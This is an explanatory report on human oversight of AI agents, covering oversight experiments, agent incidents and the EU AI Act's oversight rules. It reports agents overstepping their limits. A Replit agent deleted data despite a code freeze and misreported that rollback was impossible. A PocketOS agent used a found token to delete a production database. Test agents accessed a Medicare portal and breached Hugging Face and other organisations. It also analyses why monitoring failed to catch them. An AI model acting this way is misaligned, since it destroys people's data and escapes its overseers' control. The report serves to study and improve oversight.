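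An IBM analysis found that organisations that build control into their AI systems have 25% fewer incidents and 18% higher operating margins than those relying on manual governance, while deploying 16 times as many agents. If the 25% refers to total incidents, each of their agents would cause about 95% fewer incidents than an agent elsewhere. Better controls may contribute to that difference, but so could giving agents easier tasks or counting incidents less strictly. IBM also identified the leading group partly by its "preparedness and efficiency", so the group's higher margins may partly reflect how it was selected.

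Richer companies may be able to afford both good controls and good agents. The same problem affects EY's earlier finding, in 2025, that companies with real-time monitoring were 34% more likely to report improved revenue growth.

In OneTrust's survey, 96% of respondents said that governance, risk or review requirements had slowed, paused or complicated at least one AI project. The survey doesn't separate delays that prevented harm from those that wasted time. EY, IBM and OneTrust all sell services or software that companies might buy after reading that governance is beneficial. Their data may still be accurate, but they have a reason to emphasise favourable comparisons.

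A company could test the claim in its own operations. The insurer might introduce live monitoring in a randomly chosen half of its regional claims offices. After six months, it could have independent assessors re-examine a sample of claims from every office and compare the two groups on wrong payments, wrongful refusals and monitoring costs.

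## Experiments on whether overseers catch errors

### Why supervising automation is hard

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over routine work, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what the machine is doing, but still has to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents. They add that a more capable system makes the problem worse, because people are least prepared for the rare and difficult cases where their intervention matters most.

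A claims handler who has settled burst-pipe claims for ten years would probably question a plumber's invoice for $9,100. After several years of only approving the agent's payments, she may have lost her sense of what repairs cost. A colleague who joined after the company began using the agent may never have learned what they cost.

Bainbridge's argument concerns changes over months or years, but other problems can appear within minutes. Automation bias can mislead even an overseer skilled enough to see that a suggestion is wrong. People are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own, an effect called anchoring. Overseers can also become less vigilant after a run of good results. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One checked the system's work at first but later stopped: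 "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

Approval fatigue comes from the number of requests. Salerno and colleagues cite research in which people paid less attention to computer security warnings after seeing them repeatedly. A break may help a tired reviewer but won't help an alert one who trusts the agent too much, so a company needs to know which problem it has.

Mitchell and colleagues, citing a critique by Green, argue that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do, with little attention to whether they realistically can at every decision point. The EU AI Act, for example, calls for overseers of high-risk systems to remain alert to automation bias. Such a requirement could increase risk if it leads an organisation to deploy an agent it would otherwise have considered too unreliable.

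### The arithmetic of repeated approval

Suppose a reviewer answers 1,000 approval prompts, five of them for harmful actions, and has an 80% chance of catching each harmful one. Her chance of catching all five is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, so her chance of missing at least one is about 67%. At 15 seconds per prompt, the work takes four hours and ten minutes.

This calculation assumes that her attention stays constant and that one miss doesn't make another more likely. If she became tired and her chance of catching each of the last three harmful prompts fell to 60%, the chance of at least one miss would rise to 86%. To keep the chance of a miss below 5%, she would have to catch each harmful prompt about 99% of the time. Two recent experiments found detection rates well below 80%, although neither measured performance over a four-hour shift.

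### Approving actions that nobody requested

The first, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* by Ting Yan, concerns people who don't work in software. In August 2026, 113 US adults supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed the same 18 actions to everyone. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven were "overreach", meaning they went beyond what the user had requested.

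Yan compared three ways of giving permission. One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a language model had reviewed the actions in advance. It allowed eight and referred ten to the participant, and those ten included all seven cases of overreach. The third group set rules before the day began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

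| | Approval of every action | Automated review first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about overreach | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group with its own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, its blocking rate was 20 percentage points below that of the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval, 8 to 32 points). The 14.5-point gap between the rules group and the automated-review group was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the rules group after the original random assignment had ended, but excluding these participants gave a similar result.

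The rules gave little protection because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions produced a prompt, and participants approved 133 of those 199. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so participants had explicitly approved 90% of the overreach actions that went ahead.

Approval fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since all the decisions together took about two minutes. Participants in the rules group also saw fewer prompts about overreach than the other groups and approved a larger share of them. Part of the difference may be due to selection, because people who strongly objected to an action could block it with "never", leaving more willing people to answer the prompts. That could matter for private information, where ten of the 35 participants chose "never", but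 in the other categories at least 29 chose "ask". Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger. Yan did not ask participants why they approved the actions, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. All 31 participants in the rules group who were asked to approve a call to the airport to confirm a flight did so, and many travellers would welcome such a call. It is more worrying that 17 of 23 let the agent read private messages, though the messages were not their own. The experiment measured whether people kept the agent to its assigned task, which is a stricter test than whether they prevented harm.

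Participants in all three groups reported high control over the agent, so an insurer that asked its handlers whether they felt in control would learn little about how much overreach they allowed.

Yan suggests showing users which future actions an "ask" rule would send back to them. The software could also detect repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient. Salerno and colleagues' warning about repeated approvals applies to such rules. If a tired handler approves ten payments to the same plumber without reading them, a rule based on those approvals would allow every later payment to him, even though she never checked the first ten.

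Written rules also depend on software correctly recognising what an action does. Yan's experiment avoided this problem by using categories the researcher had checked beforehand. In a separate test, a language model sorted tools into categories, and simulated "never" rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11% but increased unnecessary prompts.

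### Defects that pass the tests

Dissanayake and colleagues' own experiment gives a clearer measure of missed errors, because each defect made the agent's work objectively wrong. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of the programming language Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two, the agent's code was correct. In another two, the code had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect but still passed the tests. The instructions warned participants that code could pass the tests without meeting every requirement.

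Participants fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). One result was missing. Most participants did try to check the agent's work, as the table shows.

| What happened in the silent-defect tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| The participant made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The participant tested a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
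| The participant's check exposed the defect, but she did not recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| The participant fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, and testing a cancelled charge, which was also part of the task, might not either. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see the error at once, because the balance should have been zero. Similarly, asking the claims agent to "check the payment again" might not expose a misread invoice.

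Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when the researchers compared one person's ratings across tasks. Differences between people's ratings were little guide to who had checked more carefully. Among the 16 participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other, the average thoroughness rating was nearly a point higher on the task where they caught it.

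Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Part of the extra time may have gone into the repair, so the difference doesn't show that slowing everyone down would double detection. Participants who fixed defects also spent a larger share of their time without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that rates reviewers by clicks and keystrokes could misclassify this time as inattention. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

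Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. But only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced, so these percentages are imprecise. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so an insurer shouldn't assume that its handlers will get better at checking claims by using an agent often.

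After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to make additional checks, but they recognised defects more often. Feedback may have caused the improvement, but every participant received it, so practice could also have contributed. One participant said an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly.

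Seeing an agent fail may also make people more attentive for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the result is only suggestive. If the pattern holds, an insurer can't rely on last month's well-publicised error to keep its handlers alert today.

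The overall figure of 39% shouldn't be treated as a general detection rate. Detection rates ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on the billing task, so a different choice of defects could have produced a very different average.

### When to ask for confirmation

If people can't check everything an agent does, software might help by choosing when to ask them. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people review agents' work. The participants usually checked whether the result looked right, searched the agent's steps for the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the remaining work.

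Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a mathematical model that chooses confirmation points to minimise the expected total time. For each possible point, the model adds the time the user needs to confirm the work to the expected time needed to fix an error made since the last check. Fixing an error includes finding the first wrong step, correcting it and repeating everything from there. To get the expected time, the model weights the time to fix an error at each step by the probability that the first error occurred there.

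The probability of an error grows quickly with the length of a task. If each step is correct with probability *p* and one error makes all later states wrong, the chance of finishing *n* steps without an error is *pⁿ*. For an eight-step shopping task in which each step is 87.5% reliable, that chance is about 34%.

Suppose the claims agent takes ten steps of 20 seconds each and makes an error at step 2. If the handler checks only at the end, the agent runs all ten steps and then repeats nine, taking 380 seconds. If she checks after step 3, the agent repeats two steps and then completes the other seven, taking 240 seconds. The early check saves 140 seconds, minus the time she spends on it. If the error had occurred at step 9, the early check would have found nothing and only added to her work.

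The researchers tested the model with 48 participants, who each supervised simulated agents that edited images, filled a shopping cart and played a cooking game. They compared the model's confirmation points with a single confirmation at the end. The model's schedule reduced average completion time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 participants preferred it. It reduced completion time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

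These results support using intermediate checks to reduce repeated work. They don't show that people catch more errors, because Zhou and colleagues measured time and preference. Most participants agreed in a questionnaire that the checks reduced errors, but people's impressions of their own oversight were unreliable in the other two experiments. The study also didn't compare the model's schedule with approval of every step, so it can't show how many more errors would be missed if a company asked for approval less often.

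The model is based on the assumption that a user who looks at the agent's work can tell whether it is correct. This is reasonable for an item missing from a shopping cart, but not for a silent defect. Even in the first study, with eight people, participants failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 trials. In two of those, the agent had chosen a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport, and participants had no clear standard for whether the booking was wrong. An insurer could have the same difficulty with a claim that depends on what counts as reasonable wear to a carpet.

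Confirmation points chosen to save time can also differ from those chosen to prevent harm. A mistaken payment may take only ten seconds to redo correctly, but money sent to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. Zhou and colleagues recommend extending the model to include factors such as money and risk, and studying mandatory checks for high-stakes actions regardless of how accurate the agent is.

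### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents gradually weaken the abilities their overseers need. An agent takes over the work that kept an overseer's skills fresh, gives her more material than she can read, and asks for approval in a way that rewards speed. She then relies more on the agent because she can no longer judge its work independently.

The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as evidence of good work when they train or evaluate an agent, careless approvals could favour agents that produce confident, easily skimmed plans, which would then encourage even less scrutiny. The risk is plausible, but the paper does not measure it in a deployed product.

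The remedies require changes to both the product and the workplace. Developers can deliberately slow the user down, for instance by having her record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation. Employers can rotate staff, schedule breaks and train people to recognise typical errors. They can also have staff regularly do the underlying work without AI, so that someone still understands it well enough to intervene. The table applies the main remedies to the insurer and compares them with the experimental evidence.

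| Remedy | What the insurer could do | Bearing of the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Ask the handler to estimate the repair cost before she sees the agent's figure | Could prompt the targeted checks that many people omitted in the coding experiment, but none of the three experiments tested it |
| Rotation and breaks | Alternate reviewing with other work | Sessions were too short to show whether this helps |
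| Training | Let handlers practise on misread invoices and wrongly applied clauses, then show them what they missed | Detection rose after feedback, though practice may explain part of the rise |
| Skill preservation | Have each handler settle some claims without the agent | Skilled programmers caught more defects, but nobody measured whether their skills declined |

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. They also recommend monitoring whether reviewers become faster or disagree less often during a session, but warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance that employers could use to evaluate performance. If the insurer rewarded handlers for disagreeing with the agent, some would start rejecting correct payments.

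One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions over several steps, which are harder to follow. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that users rarely study explanations closely and that a wrong explanation can mislead them. Both replies are reasonable, but the paper relies on earlier research and does not test the remedies on people supervising agents. Its claim that oversight degrades the overseer over time is therefore less well supported than the simpler claim that overseers miss errors.

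### Intervening only when it matters

The main reply, from Anthropic and others, is that people need not approve every action if they can intervene when it matters. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes that the agent request confirmation when its next step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside its ordinary scope, and that the user be able to pause it or take over. Dissanayake and colleagues also reject constant monitoring, because checking everything would defeat the purpose of delegation.

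Asking the reviewer less often can reduce the risk of missing a harmful prompt, provided that the selection is good. Suppose software reduces the 1,000 prompts to 100 and keeps all five harmful ones. In the same four hours, the reviewer could spend about two and a half minutes on each. If this raised her chance of catching each harmful prompt to 95%, the chance of missing at least one would fall from 67% to 23%. But if the software allowed one of the five harmful actions without asking her, she could not stop it at that point.

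Selecting the right actions for human review may not be enough. In Yan's automated-review group, the model referred every overreach action to a person, but people still approved 46% of them. These participants received fewer prompts than the group that reviewed everything, yet they did not block a larger share of the overreach. They may have needed more information about why an action exceeded the task, or they may have liked what the agent proposed.

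The coding experiment is the strongest evidence against relying on people to decide when to intervene. Visible failures gave participants a reason to look closer, but silent defects did not, and most participants who missed the silent defects were confident. So experienced Claude Code users, who interrupt about 9% of turns, may be intervening at the right moments or only when something looks wrong.

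Mitchell and colleagues recommend limits on what an agent may do alone, automated checks for properties that need no human judgement, and reviews that group related actions together. These remedies are compatible with fewer approvals. They disagree with the reply mostly about what a person needs when the agent does ask for approval. A pause button does not provide the skill, time or information a person needs to refuse.

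### What laboratory tasks leave out

Dhanorkar and colleagues observe that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success. The experiments by Yan, Zhou and colleagues, and Dissanayake and colleagues share some of these limits.

None of these experiments lasted long enough to test Bainbridge's argument. Yan's participants finished the whole study in about 11 minutes, and Zhou and colleagues' sessions lasted about 15. A handler's skills might decline over two years of supervising an agent, or she might learn which mistakes it tends to make. Researchers would have to follow the same people at work to find out.

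The participants were not experts supervising agents in their own jobs. Yan excluded people who worked in software, and most of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants described their Python skills as intermediate. A professional who knows the customer, the rules and the usual sums might catch more errors. But she might also trust an agent more after hundreds of correct results, which no participant had time to see.

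Little was at stake in these experiments because the agents spent no real money and deleted no real files. One programmer in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem worth much effort. Real consequences could make overseers more attentive, but workplaces also have deadlines, and a claims handler with forty claims waiting may have less time than a participant in a laboratory.

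Errors were also unusually common. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, and two-thirds of the tasks in the coding experiment contained a defect. If a claims agent makes a mistake in one case in 200, the handler may see correct work for days before she sees an error. Laboratory participants could be more suspicious than she is, because they often encounter problems and know that researchers are studying them.

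The results are hardest to extend to medicine, hiring and public decisions, where the correct answer may be disputed or emerge only much later. A programmer can test code by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking whether the balance is zero, but a recruiter who rejects an applicant on an agent's advice will usually never learn how well that person would have done the job. She therefore can't get the kind of feedback that preceded the improvement in the coding experiment.

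## What incident reports show

Incident reports describe failures that did real damage, unlike the experiments, in which researchers planted the errors and nobody lost anything when a participant missed one. Their value as evidence about the supervision of deployed agents depends on what the agent was doing at the time.

When customers use an agent, they choose its task, and the product's usual safeguards normally apply. A developer's own staff also use agents for real work, but they are specialists, and their employer controls both the agent and the monitoring. An agent under test or in training may be running without the usual safeguards, on a task designed to make it attack something. Only failures during customers' use are direct evidence about deployed agents, and they are a minority of the best-documented cases. None of the cases below clearly comes from a developer's everyday internal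 work.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building a web application with an agent from Replit, a platform for writing and running software. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had spent nine days on the application, which was for a database of business contacts. He then told the agent to "freeze" the code, meaning it should make no more changes. When he returned, the agent had erased the data.

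Lemkin had restricted the agent only through instructions. SFist (2025) quotes one that was meant to keep a human in the loop: "always show all proposed changes before implementing". But the agent could still alter the live production database without waiting for him. An insurer would be in the same position if it told its claims agent not to pay disputed claims but left it connected to the payment system.

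The damage was reversible, although the agent told Lemkin that it wasn't. He tried a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, and it worked, as his post in LatestLY confirms. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. The agent may have made up its answer or lacked information about the feature. A user who believed the agent might have given up on data he could have recovered in minutes.

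Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Fortune (2025) reports that the company introduced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode. None of these changes requires the user to watch the agent more closely.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database and recent backups. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

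The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. When it ran into a mismatch in login credentials, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, using an access token it had found. PocketOS hadn't realised that the token allowed deletions, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*.

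Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Railway's tokens had broad permissions, its interface deleted volumes without asking for confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data. A narrower token or a confirmation step could have prevented the loss, and separate backups would have made the data easy to restore.

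The agent did not ask anyone before acting, and the deletion took nine seconds. An employee watching the session probably could not have read the command and understood which volume it referred to before the data was gone.

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage that left the rental companies without a working system while PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand. The Verge later reported that PocketOS got the data back. According to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), a weaker source, Railway's chief executive helped restore it within an hour of joining the discussion of Crane's post, which had 4.5 million views. A company with a smaller audience might have waited longer.

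The Verge also cautions that parts of the story come from the chatbot's own description of what it did. The Replit agent's widely quoted statement that it had "panicked" is likewise the agent's own account. A language model will produce an explanation when asked, but that explanation is weaker evidence than a log of its actions.

### The Medicare portal

On 24 September 2026, the Australian government announced that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to early reports, the agent had been researching public spending on medicine, which made it sound as if a customer or an employee had wanted the information.

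The agent was being tested. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company's models had accessed government websites "during internal training and evaluation", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the access to the Medicare portal happened during the evaluation of an unreleased model. An OpenAI spokesperson had earlier said, in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, that the models were trying to look up answers to questions about Australia, so the question about medical spending was most likely a test question.

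Documents tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November make it possible to reconstruct the delay. The table follows Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which describes the documents, and gives times in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 am (18 June in the United States) | The agent, running without the usual safeguards of public models, gains access to the portal | 0 |
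| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the access | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |

The interval was just under 83 days. Counting from 18 June to 10 September gives 84, but that count combines an American date with an Australian one.

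Nearly two-thirds of that time passed before OpenAI documented what its agent had done. OpenAI found the access only because the Hugging Face breach in July led it to review "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The government's own systems had not detected it either, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese acknowledged in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

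The other 29 days passed between OpenAI's internal record and its email. OpenAI sent the email to an address where the public reports security weaknesses, and it sat there for almost 36 hours. Kwon told the hearing that the company had learned it was better to inform those affected "even with partial information".

The practical harm seems to have been small. The agent read parts of the portal's internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records or deleted anything. The government could repair the portal but could not undo the agent's reading of non-public files.

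### Two failures of supervision in tests

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in cybersecurity tests got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an OpenAI team had noticed in late May that there was unauthorised internet access and that agents were sending each other messages. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant those signs were, and the tests resumed.

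The agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion, stopped it on the company's own systems and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI received its first security alert on 19 July and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in its first public statement that Hugging Face was already containing the damage when the two companies' teams made contact.

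OpenAI already had software that monitored agents' written reasoning. It covered many training runs and most of the staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, because the company had improved its monitoring using lessons from the incident. An alert would also have helped only if someone had responded in time. OpenAI has since told staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

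Anthropic checked its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) dates the earliest case to April. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, identified all three cases on 24 July, began notifying the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

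The models were instructed to break into simulated systems and told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error at the testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. Neither company knew until Anthropic added more monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). The evidence had been available earlier, and O'Neill and Ghaffary's *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reports that Anthropic admitted it could have done more to review network logs and test transcripts. The two organisations Anthropic had contacted by then hadn't noticed anything either.

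Neither case shows how often a customer's agent would do something similar. Anthropic's models were supposed to attack, and both companies had removed safeguards that their public products have. In OpenAI's later experiments, running the models with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test more than 100-fold. That is the company's own result for one test, but it is a good reason not to assume that a product will fail as often as a model does in testing.

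The cases are more informative about supervision. Both companies employ specialists and keep detailed records, and both knew they were testing dangerous abilities, but they still discovered the intrusions late. An insurer with fewer specialists shouldn't assume that keeping logs means somebody will read them.

### Detection and the power to stop

The table compares the five cases. The detection times are approximate because companies rarely publish the moment when someone first noticed a problem.

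| Case | Limits on the agent | Live monitoring | Time until people noticed | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit (customer use) | Spoken or written instructions, with write access to live data | The user was away from the project | When he returned | None in practice, because he found out afterwards |
| PocketOS (customer use) | A broad token and no confirmation before deletion | The agent asked nobody | Within a day | Almost none in nine seconds |
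| Medicare portal (test) | The portal's access blocks, without the usual product safeguards | Neither OpenAI nor the government noticed | Up to 54 days | Unused, because nobody knew |
| Hugging Face (test) | An isolated test environment that failed | Reasoning monitors were not running | Hugging Face within 5 days of 11 July, OpenAI after 8 | Hugging Face stopped the activity on its own systems |
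| Anthropic's tests | An instruction saying there was no internet, and a faulty configuration | Staff reviewed too few logs and transcripts | About three months for the earliest case | One model stopped by itself; a software registry removed another's malicious package |

People noticed the customer-side failures quickly because the agents had destroyed something in daily use, such as a database the business needed to run. When an agent reads a file without permission, everything keeps working, so someone has to look for the evidence. The intrusion at Hugging Face was an exception because the company was monitoring its own systems.

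This makes the two customer cases a poor guide to how fast companies detect mistakes in general. The insurer would know within minutes if the claims agent deleted every policy, but if it misread one invoice in 200, the insurer might find out only when a customer complained, and overpaid customers seldom complain. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment also had trouble noticing defects that didn't make a test fail.

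A stop button would have been of little use to PocketOS. Protection against an action that takes seconds and may be irreversible has to be in place beforehand, through narrower permissions or a confirmation that the agent cannot skip. The activity around Hugging Face lasted for days, long enough for live monitoring to help, but the monitoring would also have needed someone who understood the warning signs and had the authority to halt the tests.

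### The missing denominator

Incident reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate because they provide neither a full count of failures nor the number of runs. The count of failures is incomplete because companies have little reason to publicise a mistake that no outsider has noticed. An insurer that lost a day's claims notes, for example, might quietly restore a backup. The public knows about Replit and PocketOS because Lemkin and Crane posted about their losses. Within days of Lemkin's post, Vanlightly came across another case, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a user who was only trying it out.

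Developers also choose how much to disclose. OpenAI published a long technical report on the Hugging Face breach, but the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter that the company had not released the logs he had asked for. METR, which investigated the breach with Redwood Research, has called for independent investigations to establish which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed and whether training caused the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

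Incident databases collect information that is already public, and they can repeat its errors. The machine-written summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", though PocketOS later recovered its data. AI Incident Database's *Replit* also records significant data loss, although the rollback succeeded. A news story in the same database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) dates the PocketOS deletion to "Friday, April 25". But 25 April was a Saturday, and Crane's post from that day places the deletion on the previous afternoon.

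The databases are also small compared with what companies report privately. The Medicare case is number 1707 in the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* listing, and that numbering covers AI systems of every kind. If each of the 2,000 executives in IBM's survey spoke for a different organisation, they reported about 108,000 agent incidents in a single year. Most were probably too minor for a public database, but the published cases must still be a small and unusual selection.

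The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic found its three cases, and OpenAI found the Medicare access, in reviews they began after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI is now examining tests dating back to November 2025, and by 10 October it had notified Australia about a sixth government website. Anthropic told the October hearing that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. A rise in reported cases during 2026 could therefore mean that agents failed more often, that companies ran more of them, or that more people were checking.

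For deployed agents, the number of runs is also unknown. Suppose two products each have ten published reports of an agent deleting data. If customers ran one product 10,000 times and the other 10 million times, the first would have a failure rate 1,000 times higher, but an incident database would list ten reports for each.

Anthropic's review is a rare case in which the total number of runs is known. It found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. But four of the six were attempts at the same exercise, so those four are hardly independent. The rate also applies only to hacking tests in which the model could have reached the internet, and it leaves out any intrusion the reviewers missed. It can't be used to predict how often a claims agent would exceed its authority.

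An insurer could calculate how often its own agent makes unauthorised payments, because it knows how many claims the agent has handled. If it checked 40,000 claims and found no unauthorised payments, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 13,000, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of finding none. This assumes that the claims are independent and that the checkers would have recognised every unauthorised payment.

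## What the law requires and what it leaves to choice

The EU AI Act's detailed rules on human oversight would not require the insurer to have anyone supervise its household claims agent, because they apply only to high-risk systems. In insurance, the Act's high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). An agent that helps price life insurance will therefore need a competent overseer once the duties take effect. Other laws may still protect a household customer, particularly data protection law, which gives people some rights against fully automated decisions.

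### How an agent comes to count as high-risk

The Act has no separate high-risk category for agents. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices or lifts, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is one of the uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The "provider", normally the developer, defines that purpose through its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

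General-purpose agents are difficult to classify because their makers advertise them for almost any task. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat an agent as high-risk if its materials present it as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising showed the agent ranking job applicants. Many of the enterprise platforms in the AI Agent Index could be affected. But the guidelines are a draft and will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

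Adding a human approver does not take a system out of the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explains that human involvement leaves the system's purpose unchanged. A provider can claim an exemption only if the system does one of the following:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories.
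- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment.
- It prepares material for an assessment that somebody else will make.

The provider itself decides whether a system qualifies for the exemption, and must document its reasoning. It can never claim the exemption for a system that profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate them.

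Agents will be harder to exempt than single-purpose software, because the Commission would assess connected components as one system. Software that only copies details from CVs into a database could be exempt, but if it feeds an agent that ranks the applicants, the whole arrangement is high-risk. This stops a company from avoiding the rules by dividing one decision among several small programs. The draft still allows an exemption for genuinely separable functions, so a provider has a reason to sell its interview scheduler as a separate product.

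A deployer can also become the provider by changing an agent's purpose. Suppose a developer clearly excludes recruitment from its office agent's intended uses, but the insurer uses the agent to rank job applicants anyway. The insurer then takes on the provider's duties, including the duty to design the system for oversight, even though it probably cannot inspect the underlying model.

### Designing a system for oversight

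Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must enable its overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
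- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely with a button or similar procedure.

The provider can build these measures into the product, set out measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. An agent that acts alone should therefore have stronger safeguards than one that only makes suggestions, but the Article does not specify which ones.

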